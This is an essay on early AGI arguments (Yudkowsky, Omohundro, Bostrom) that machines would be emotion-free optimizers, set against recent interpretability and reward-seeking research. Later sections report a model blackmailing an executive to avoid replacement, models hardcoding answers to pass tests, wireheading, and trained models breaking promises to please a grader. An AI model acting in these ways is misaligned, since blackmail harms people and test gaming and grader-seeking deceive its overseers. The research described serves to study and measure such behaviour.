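# Artificial general intelligence as an emotion-free optimizer: the early arguments, 2001 to 2012

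## What did the early writers claim, and whom were they answering?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can work on the whole range of problems that people can, rather than on one narrow task such as chess. Between 2001 and 2012, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed an influential account of how such a system would make decisions. They described it as an optimizer, a system that has a goal, predicts what each available action would lead to, and picks the action it expects to serve the goal best. They argued that it would have no human emotions unless someone built them in. In 2001 Yudkowsky offered this mainly as reassurance, because a machine that feels no resentment will not rebel out of resentment. By 2008, however, he presented it mainly as a warning that such a machine would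 also have no kindness to restrain it.

### From the Extropians list to SL4

The argument began on mailing lists. At the end of 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, posted to Extropians, a list for enthusiasts of future technology. He suggested that programmers should give AIs "ethics instead of emotion" and let them loose. In *Re: Goal-based AI*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) objected that this assumed a distinction between ethics and emotion that nobody had adequately explained.

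In February 1999, Bostrom argued in *Re: Posthuman mind control* that an intelligent agent needs goals but not emotions. Emotions are "not logically necessary", he wrote, since one can imagine a cold but shrewd military commander who does his job efficiently and feels nothing about it. The commander still has to know what he is trying to achieve. Bostrom took this to be true by definition, because intelligent behaviour is purposeful action and purposeful action needs a purpose. Yudkowsky went further in the same thread, also in a post titled *Re: Posthuman mind control*, calling human emotions a "legacy system" and goals "entirely unnecessary". Within about two years he had changed his mind. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he held that any real-world AI would choose its actions by reference to goals.

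By then the discussion had its own mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", which was for the most startling ideas about the future, superhuman AI above all. One member's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes it as Yudkowsky's offshoot from Extropians. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. It dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, to July of that year. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list.

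Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced a draft of his treatise *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI) on 18 April 2001, after eight months of work. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June. He used "Friendly" to mean that an AI's actions benefit people and do not harm them. He said explicitly that the word did not imply copying the human instinct for friendship.

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky published a long series of posts there on minds and goals in 2008. Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives", from the same year, argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) added that high intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and neither paper's argument required the system to have emotions.

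### Goals, utility and two senses of "emotion"

CFAI supplied much of the vocabulary. A supergoal is something a mind wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it leads to a supergoal, as getting into the car leads to driving to work. Bostrom calls these final and instrumental goals.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, a subgoal has value only because it leads to a further goal, and he gave a worked example. Suppose a mind rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94. Doing A is then worth the difference, 14.81, and an event E with an 83% chance of bringing A about is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. If the purpose behind A later matters less, so that doing A rates only 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and the value of E to 8.35. Nothing in this scheme corresponds to the fondness that can make a person cling to a means after its purpose has faded.

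Decision theorists express the same idea with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An optimizer in the strict sense maximizes expected utility. For each action *a* it takes every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies the outcome's utility by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The system then takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities come from its beliefs and the utilities from its goals, and either can be wrong without the other. In CFAI's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

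Yudkowsky did not think that people work this way. He wrote that a person's supergoals could be seen as their declared philosophy, their emotions, or pain and pleasure, and he called the whole arrangement a "godawful mess". He proposed the clean separation for machines, in particular for the seed AI, which can understand and rewrite its own code and so improve itself, perhaps very fast.

"Emotion" has two senses here. A functional emotion is an internal state that does what an emotion does, such as shifting attention or changing choices, whether or not it is felt. A felt emotion is a conscious experience. The early writers were concerned with what machines would do, so their arguments apply to functional emotions and mostly leave experience aside. Researchers can look for functional emotions by examining a system's workings, but there is no agreed test for felt ones. In *Emotion Concepts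 and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a representation is a functional emotion only if it changes what the system does.

### The claim and its limits

The early writers shared the claim that human emotions are not part of intelligence as such, and that a machine will lack them unless something puts them there. The shortest statement of it comes from a bystander, Lee Corbin. In May 2001 Damien Sullivan joked on a mailing list that if he were an evolved AI he might not thank his creators, and imagined the machine's complaint at length. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Corbin (2001) called this a very common error and cited what Yudkowsky "(usually) never tires of stating", that such emotions do not happen unless someone designs them or they evolve.

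Corbin was a little unfair to Sullivan, because Corbin's rule made an exception for evolved AIs and Sullivan's AI was evolved. Yudkowsky thought the exception was narrow, because programs evolved on a computer would not face the same pressures that shaped our ancestors.

The claim concerns what happens by default, and Yudkowsky never held that machines could not have emotions. In August 1997, in *Emotions: The Easy Part*, he had called emotional computers a simple problem that needed only a way to make them sell. In CFAI he advised researchers to build the Friendly AIs first and then "experiment with humanlike emotions" while other AIs stand by to help if something goes wrong. He looked forward to a future with AIs as friends and drinking companions.

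The claim still allows a machine to act as if it had emotions. Another member of the list, Robert Wasley, pointed out that designers everywhere were trying to make machines seem human so that people would feel comfortable with them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, conceded that even a Friendly AI might need a "personality overlay" that appeared to take offence at insults. He credited the idea to an episode of a Japanese animated series about androids. The overlay would serve the subgoal of not frightening people and leave the underlying goals unchanged, so on this view an angry reply from a machine is poor evidence of anger in either sense of the word.

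In a footnote in CFAI, Yudkowsky wrote that a fairly stupid AI asked to react to a punch might simply retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature. It might just as easily go for the attacker's throat, or start crying and complain that the attacker had stopped loving it. He treated this as a malfunction of a crude system and did not pursue the idea that human writing might be one source of emotional behaviour in a machine.

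Lacking emotion is also different from suppressing it. CFAI mocks the film cliché that "All AIs behave like emotionally repressed humans". In such films the machine shows flickers of feeling but refuses to admit them. Under enough stress the feeling breaks out, so an AI unmoved by thousands of deaths suffers remorse on killing its creator. An evil AI makes speeches to justify itself. Yudkowsky's point was that these films assume a human temperament, whereas an AI would have no emotions to repress. For the same reason he called the idea of a machine rebellion, with its overtones of "hidden, burning resentment", outright silly. He still thought that an AI whose Friendliness failed might well act in ways people would consider hostile, though it would not be acting out of resentment.

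Yudkowsky drew CFAI's list of frequently asked questions from years of mailing-list discussion. By 2001 he had met one objection so often that he wrote it as a fill-in-the-blank template. Someone asks what happens if the AI decides to do "[something only a human would want]", and Yudkowsky answers that the instinct to do it would not appear in the code by itself. Someone replies that the behaviour is useful, so the AI will adopt it anyway. Yudkowsky grants that the AI may do the useful thing, but only as a subgoal and for as long as it serves the supergoal.

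### Hibbard's proposal: machines that love people

Few of these opponents had published anything. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in *Re: Two draft papers* that he had mostly met the arguments in conversation or emails, and that people do not expect an email written in thirty minutes to meet the standards of a journal. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, was an exception. He had set out a rival proposal in a 2001 journal article, "Super-Intelligent Machines", and then in a book.

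Hibbard wanted to give machines emotions, above all "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict securities prices. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard said that constraining machines by laws instead would not work, and compared it to running them on the fixed, hand-written rules of an expert system, an older kind of program.

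Hibbard's position was closer to the SL4 view than the word "love" suggests. A summary of his book posted to the list in October 2002 included a warning that building machines to mimic human emotions would be "suicidal". By emotions Hibbard meant whatever defines reward and punishment for a learning system. In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, James Rogers (2002) agreed with the warning, though he thought little of the rest of the summary. He described emotions as "default goal generators" that evolved to give newborn animals something to pursue, and he too preferred human happiness as a guide for machines. In CFAI's vocabulary, Hibbard's love is a supergoal. The real disagreement was over whether his method would install the supergoal he intended.

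Yudkowsky thought it would install something else. By May 2003 he was objecting that vast numbers of tiny "micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well. Hibbard (2003) quoted this passage in order to answer it in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. The better-known version of the objection is in section 6.2 of Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. It retells a possibly apocryphal story about a US Army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky argued that a network trained to recognize smiles might likewise respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face, and he asked whether a machine with enough power would tile the galaxy with such pictures.

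Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, made three complaints. He said he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that a superintelligence would read human expressions better than any person does, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. He also pointed out that his 2004 paper had replaced the fixed recognizer of the 2001 design with one that keeps learning, under correction from the people it currently recognizes as human. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

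A machine can distinguish a drawing from a face and still act on a hard-wired score that counts them alike. Yudkowsky argued that no separate AI exists behind the code to inspect it and reject it when it misfires. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. At an early stage, the machine cannot fill space with smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for doing so. By the time it can, the frowns of a few humans are negligible compared with the number of smiley faces. He admitted that he too had for some years judged how "stupid" an outcome was by how far it was from his own aims.

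Hibbard had the stronger argument on a narrower point, because Yudkowsky had shown one way the training could go wrong but not that it must. Yudkowsky also saw "no relevant difference" in the 2004 design, which seems too quick, because a recognizer that keeps learning can still receive corrections after the machine has become powerful. The weakness of that design is that anything the machine wrongly counts as human helps decide what the machine learns next. Yudkowsky kept the original example, opening his 2008 Overcoming Bias post *Magical Categories* with Hibbard's paragraph from 2001.

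Hibbard's protest at having to answer for old ideas led Yudkowsky to say where he stood on his own old ideas. When he circulated the draft chapter, he had called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from CFAI to it. Now he wrote that he no longer espoused CFAI's ideas and had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards". He said he would not like to see someone quote CFAI as a clear case of what not to do, but that it was "a legitimate example" of that. He did not list which parts he rejected. He seems to have rejected the design and not the claim about emotions, since most of CFAI is a design for a Friendly goal system and his 2008 posts repeat its warnings against reading human traits into machines.

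## Why would a machine lack human emotions by default?

Yudkowsky's main argument came from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Its central term is the complex functional adaptation, a trait made of many interdependent parts that natural selection built up over many generations. The eye is the usual example from anatomy. Yudkowsky thought that the human emotions were adaptations of the same kind, and the argument in *Creating Friendly AI* runs roughly as follows:

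1. Human emotions are complex functional adaptations.
2. A complex functional adaptation appears only where natural selection has favoured it under particular conditions, or where a designer has deliberately built it.
3. A programmed mind has no such ancestry, and its designers need not build the emotions in.
4. Such a mind will therefore lack human emotions.

The parts of a complex adaptation are of little use alone, so they are very unlikely to appear together by accident. Yudkowsky held that such a trait will no more "spontaneously materialize" in source code than a pizza will start growing on a palm tree. He thought people found this hard to accept because many things that seem simple and natural to them depend on machinery that took millions of years to evolve.

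His account of self-serving beliefs shows how particular the conditions can be. Four equally able hunter-gatherers want to lead their tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about how well she would do. The tribe is good at detecting lies, so the third wins the most support. Over many generations, selection favours people who sincerely overrate themselves.

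Yudkowsky wrote that reproducing that pressure in a machine would require a society with both competition and cooperation, politics in which individuals can lie, and something like a face that reveals what they really believe. Without that history, an AI is as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in its own favour. But he added that a malfunction inside a mind may be more likely to affect how the mind values its own parts than how it values a tadpole.

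### Selfishness, friendship and rebellion

Yudkowsky called the absence of selfishness the "foundation stone" of Friendly AI. He used "selfishness" to mean any goal system that centres on whoever has it, not just greed. People's goals have much the same structure, but each person fills in the variable "I" with their own name. He traced this to natural selection, which acts mainly on individuals.

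Yudkowsky argued that if thinking about itself were enough to make a mind care about itself, the mind would value its goal system, the part that does the valuing. People instead value the whole person, which is what reproduces. This is good evidence that natural selection shaped human selfishness, but it does not rule out that a machine could come to care about itself in some other way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!" The AI turns round to see what is behind it, because it doesn't realise that the remark is about itself. An older AI would understand the remark, and could know its own workings in detail, but it still need not give its own welfare any special weight. The paper describes self-centred goals as "something that's added, not something that's taken away". This mattered for safety because a mind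 that never had selfish motives would not need them suppressed, whereas a designer who suppressed selfishness in an evolved mind would have to keep it suppressed even after the mind learned to rewrite itself.

He also did not want anyone to add self-interest to make AIs more lifelike. Other instincts limit human selfishness, but an AI with its own value as its only supergoal would be selfish in the way "a bacterium is selfish".

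The same reasoning implies that a machine would not develop human loyalty on its own, although people would like it to have this trait. Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents thought it would be safe to treat AIs well so that they would do the same for us. He agreed that almost any intelligent system would cooperate with those who could help or hurt it, even one whose goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake. But that motive lasts only while humans and AIs are roughly equal in power. Human friends often stay loyal even when they no longer benefit from it. Yudkowsky suspected that this evolved because fortunes change unpredictably and because people prefer allies who will not desert them. The reassuring argument of 2001 therefore already contained the later warning, although at the time he treated it as a problem for the designers to solve.

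Yudkowsky explains resentful rebellion in a similar way. In his account, our ancestors lived in tribes where politics strongly affected who got food and mates, so they evolved emotions that led them to notice exploitation, resent it and try to replace the chief. He still rejects the idea that machines will share these emotions. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the point in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They dismiss the prediction that AIs will take revenge for years of unpaid work, even though it would support their conclusion that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity.

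Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has used the premise to criticize AI safety researchers themselves. He complains that they assume any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, although AI systems do not descend from creatures that had to survive to reproduce.

### Could programmers evolve or raise an emotional machine?

One objection was that programmers might have to evolve an AI because they could not design one, and that evolution might make it selfish. Yudkowsky did not plan to use evolution, and he argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that even an evolved AI would probably not be selfish. Experimenters would probably select programs by their scores on cognitive tests. If a program already solves the tests because doing so serves its goals, selfishness gives it no further advantage. Even if the goals mutated at random, he expected the winner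 to be an AI whose supergoal was to solve whatever problem it faced. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it implies that selection could leave a machine with a goal its makers did not choose.

Others proposed to raise a young AI in a loving family. Yudkowsky answered them in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. It begins with a story he had heard about an old science fiction show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize and fly through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever from its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too. The captain has overlooked the machinery that the lever controls.

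Yudkowsky thought AI programmers made the same mistake with words. They wrote databases in which an apple is a fruit and a fruit is a food. A person who reads "apple" can draw on brain systems for recognizing, holding and tasting apples, but the database has none of them. The mistake is easy to make because people notice the word, which comes and goes, but not the brain systems behind it, which are hidden and always present.

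He then gave an example from biology. A conditional response, such as growing a thick coat only in the cold, is more complex than growing one in all weathers, because the animal needs a way to sense cold and a connection between that sensor and the machinery for growing fur. Yet someone who sees the fur appear after a cold spell may attribute it to the weather alone and overlook the role of genes.

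Children respond to their upbringing through inherited machinery of this kind. They tend to return kindness for kindness, and they do more than copy what is around them. For example, children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a new language with a proper grammar. A lizard kept at a college would not absorb the culture there, because it lacks this inherited machinery.

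Yudkowsky argued that raising an AI lovingly would not make it loving, because nothing in it would return affection by default. His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. However lovingly its parents raised it, it would still be a paperclip maximizer. Programmers could write code that made an AI return affection, but he thought it would be easier to make the machine kind unconditionally. Resentment would also have to be programmed, and he asked whether anyone was really going to write, line by line, the code for "sullen teenager AIs" that hate their programmers when they feel slighted.

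Yudkowsky made a strong case in the post that a good environment is not enough. His further claim that an AI's response to such an environment "would have to be explicitly programmed" is weaker. He acknowledged that an AI must get some information from its environment, and he called designing its response to that information the major problem. But he did not consider that a general learning procedure, applied to enough human writing, might build some of the emotional machinery without anyone specifying it.

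### What language models learn from human writing

Engineers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of mostly human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who found emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, explain that this might teach the model about emotions because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so tracking the customer's mood helps it predict the next words. Engineers then train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

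The second premise leaves out the possibility that a machine could learn emotional patterns from human writing. Humans evolved emotions and wrote under their influence, and a network can learn the patterns in that writing without having evolved or had a programmer write them in. Yudkowsky came near the idea in 2001. He expected a seed AI to have read widely on the internet and to have met thousands, if not millions, of hints that people hit back when struck. But he pictured an AI that already had its goals and used the reading as information about humans, whereas human writing shapes a language model from the start. The exception was the crude AI in his footnote, which took its reactions straight from human literature and might burst into tears after a punch.

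To find the emotion representations, Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions. For each one the model wrote 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, about a character with that emotion. Its instructions forbade it to name the emotion. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion *e* they calculated a vector:

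v(*e*) = average activity in stories about *e* − average activity across all the emotions

They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, which left a direction in the network's activity. Researchers can measure how strongly the activity points in that direction at any moment, and they can shift it either way.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that a dose of Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later stages of processing, although the user sounded just as happy. The main differences among the vectors also matched people's ratings of how pleasant (a correlation of 0.81) and how intense (0.66) emotions are. The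 researchers did not find this surprising, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might produce something similar. The match does show that the model knows a good deal about emotions, as Yudkowsky expected a mature AI would.

The experiments in which they changed the vectors are more informative. In one, the model plays an AI assistant called Alex at a fictional company. From the company's emails Alex learns that another AI is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test and never resorted to blackmail. They shifted the network's activity by 5% of its typical size, with these results:

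| Change to the network's activity | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

More calm and less calm had opposite effects, which one would not expect if the interference had merely damaged the network. The pattern recurred in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report failure or cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. As the researchers moved from strongly suppressing desperation to strongly adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. When they did the same with calm, the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

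Anger had a less regular effect. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot led Alex to tell the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. An optimizer trying to avoid replacement would be unlikely to do that. The researchers do not claim that emotion vectors are the only cause of such behaviour. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

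The emotions seem to come largely from the human text. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with the version trained only to predict text, and found broadly similar emotional activity in both. Later training shifted the balance toward brooding and gloomy emotions and away from exuberant and spiteful ones.

These results are consistent with part of the old argument, since the emotions had a source in the training data. But nobody had to design them, and a machine trained on human writing acquires by default at least some of the patterns that Yudkowsky expected it to lack.

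### Playing a part and being moved

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, another page of the supplement to their book. They answer "Probably not", arguing that a machine does not have to be humanlike to be good at solving problems, including the problem of imitating humans. An actor can play a jealous husband without being jealous. Training an AI to mimic people does not make it any sounder to infer that it has human traits, though it does make the inference more tempting.

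Philosophers have developed related views in more detail, which Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss as the roleplay hypothesis. On these views, it is useful to describe a model's output in terms of what a character believes or wants, because the output resembles that character's behaviour, but the model itself does not have genuine mental states.

The reply works well against anyone who takes a model's words at face value, because a sad message may show only that the model can write sad messages. It also limits what we can conclude from some of the laboratory evidence. For example, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced emotional writing to particular neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and confirmed their role by disabling or strengthening them. That is good evidence about how a model expresses an emotion, and a defender of the roleplay view can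 accept all of it.

The reply is harder to apply to one of the programming tasks in the Anthropic study. The model had to add up a long list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could pass the tests by checking a few of the numbers, assuming the rest were evenly spaced, and applying a formula. It cheated this way 30% of the time without interference, and every time when the researchers added desperation. An actor playing a desperate man lets the audience see the desperation, but the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of it in the example the researchers published. The desperation still changed what the model did, which makes it a functional emotion, whether or not the model felt anything.

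Some evidence supports the view that the assistant is desperate but the network playing it is not. The network represents the assistant's emotions with the same vectors it uses for those of the user and of fictional characters. These vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting mood behind them, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model works by playing the assistant, so whatever influences the character also influences what the model does. It makes little difference to someone who receives the blackmail email whether the desperation belonged to the network or to its character.

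The distinction could matter more for future systems, which are Yudkowsky and Soares's main concern. They advise predicting a powerful AI as one would a chess program, by asking which actions would make it succeed. They point out in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* that Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without any passion for chess. This shows that a machine can do at least one demanding task without emotions. But Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through billions of positions and never learned to predict human writing, so it is a poor guide to what a language model will pick up in training.

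None of the experiments shows whether a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so plainly. In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, Kaj Sotala (2025) leaves consciousness aside and asks a narrower question that is easier to investigate, which is whether the states a model reports work in it somewhat as the corresponding feelings work in a person. The blackmail and programming experiments suggest that the internal states for desperation and calm work this way in one model.

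## What would do the work of pain, pleasure and anger?

In humans, anger deters repeat attacks, pain teaches us to avoid whatever caused it, and curiosity leads to unplanned discoveries. A machine without emotions would need another way to get the same results. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that it could get them by reasoning from its goals, and he worked through several emotions to show how.

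### Hitting back

Yudkowsky's first case is someone who walks up to an AI and punches it in the nose. A human's adrenaline would flow and their hands would form fists before any conscious thought, but he expected a young AI only to shift its attention to the unexpected bad event. The AI might conclude that it had better not stand there next time. If it knew more about people, it would realize that the fist would follow it, so it would look for an earlier cause. It could block the punch, change the human's decision to throw it, or remove the motive behind the decision. He imagined the AI asking the attacker to please stop valuing the outcome in which AIs get punched.

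Hitting back would not be an obvious idea to such a mind, because a second punch seems only to add another injury. To see the point of it, the AI would have to understand that the attacker meant harm, that two parties can be opponents, as in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone they expect to hit back. It would then have to decide whether retaliation was worth the trouble. Yudkowsky thought it usually would not be, because a crowd that saw a machine punch a human would want to kill the machine, and he suggested that a programmer could punch the attacker instead.

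Yudkowsky's correspondents repeatedly told him that if an AI found that retaliation sometimes served its goals, it would turn this conclusion into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He replied that speed matters much more to humans. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a person in a fight has no time for an extra step of reasoning. Evolution also produced the instinct long before general intelligence existed. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second can recheck a familiar argument almost instantly. He estimated that an instinct would make the AI's response between 0.01% and 1% faster. It would also sometimes make the AI retaliate when its goals gave it no reason to. The AI would judge the change by the goals it already had, so it would almost certainly keep retaliation as a subgoal instead of making it an instinct.

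### Learning from failure without pain

Pain makes us less likely to repeat what led to it, warns of damage, and pulls our attention away from what we were doing. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to examine its own workings could do all of this on purpose. In his example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It works out that the distraction delayed it, so it gives more priority to the routines that had suggested watching the floor and less to those that distracted it. If it has broken a toe, it walks carefully, because a worse fracture would stop it from crossing other rooms.

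After a success, the AI can strengthen the routines that helped, which is part of what pleasure does for people. It can also improve a routine that failed but came close, which he thought human feedback was too crude to do. Human pain, by contrast, can continue when there is nothing to learn from it and no way to escape it.

A primitive AI could not reflect on itself in this way, but Yudkowsky argued that probability theory would achieve most of the same results. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce a loud noise, and which has a camera, a microphone and a monitor that it can flash. During a thunderstorm it observes that noise tends to follow flashes of light, and that brighter flashes bring louder noise sooner. It becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. But lightning causes both the light and the noise, so flashing the monitor will not produce a noise.

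If the AI's hypothesis is right, a flash will produce a noise 95% of the time. The noise is worth 100 and a flash costs 1. There is also a 1% chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment, whatever the AI does. If *p* is the AI's confidence in its hypothesis, the net value of flashing the monitor, compared with doing nothing, is:

95*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*) − 1 − 0.95 = 94.05*p* − 1

The first term is the expected value of a noise that the flash causes, and the second is the expected value of lucky lightning if the hypothesis is wrong. The AI then subtracts the penalty for flashing and the 0.95 it could expect from lucky lightning if it did nothing. At 80% confidence the result is 74.24, so the AI flashes the monitor.

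No noise follows. Silence had a 5% chance if the hypothesis was right and was practically certain if it was wrong, so by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the AI's confidence becomes:

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 17%

Another flash is still worth a try. After a second silence it is not:

| Silent flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net value of flashing again |
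|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.7 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.07 |

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI tries twice to produce thunder by flashing its monitor, then stops only because it now assigns a lower probability to that working. An onlooker might call it discouraged. Yudkowsky compared this AI with a system in which value spreads by association. After seeing flashes and thunder together, that system would come to value flashes themselves and would keep flashing its monitor even when no thunder followed.

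### Curiosity and boredom

Yudkowsky argued that an AI using the same arithmetic would not lose its curiosity after a few failures if its programmers told it in advance that exploration rarely succeeds but is sometimes enormously valuable. In his example, they are 98% confident that curiosity leads to a valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. The AI therefore expects most tries to fail, and each failure lowers the odds on curiosity by only a tenth of one percent, whereas a silent flash cuts the odds on the lightning hypothesis to a twentieth. The AI's confidence falls to 97% only after 416 failures in a row, to 90% after 1,694 and to 10% after 6,086.

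Yudkowsky expected the result to look, to a human, like exploration for its own sake, but in January 2009 he emphasized the difference between the two. His post *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He wrote that evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but that people now want novelty for itself. A paperclip maximizer would explore only to find better ways of making paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would spend more of its time using the best method it had found, "over and over and over again".

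The two positions are compatible, because a subgoal can replace curiosity as long as there is something useful left to find. But in 2001 Yudkowsky was reassuring people who feared that a machine without human drives would be crippled, and by 2009 he was warning that such a machine might work very well and have no use for the variety that people value.

### Pursuing the signal instead of the goal

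In a footnote to the lightning example, Yudkowsky left open whether the AI's goal is a noise in the room or just a high reading from its microphone. The arithmetic is the same for both, but an AI whose goal is the reading would do better to tamper with the microphone. Pursuing an internal signal of success instead of success itself is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and ignored food. Some people told Yudkowsky that every goal-directed mind must end up this way, because whatever registers success becomes the real goal.

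He replied that this argument proves too much. If a mind had to confuse success with the counter that records it, it should also confuse the counter with its own beliefs about the counter, and so on without end. He also pointed out that a mind chooses between futures by its present goals, so it would be alarmed by a future in which it blissfully runs up the counter and achieves nothing. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made a similar point about a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, but this doesn't help if its goal is to win games.

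This is a good reply if the machine already has a goal about the outside world, but it does not show that training will produce such a machine. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that if an AI wireheads, we were wrong about its goal from the start. On their account, its goal was always to raise the number, and the useful work was a means of doing so.

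The problem arises in practice with language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what the grader rewards will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two models apart. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

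The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the grader opposes it

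A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), details a test of honesty that also showed the effect. In the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In another case, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random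 odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

The models were trying to please the grader, not to take over the scoring, so this is not wireheading in the strict sense. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. But their results show that training can make a model more attentive to the measure of success, even against the wishes of the people the measure was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the designers have already avoided this.

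### Anger and loyalty as commitments

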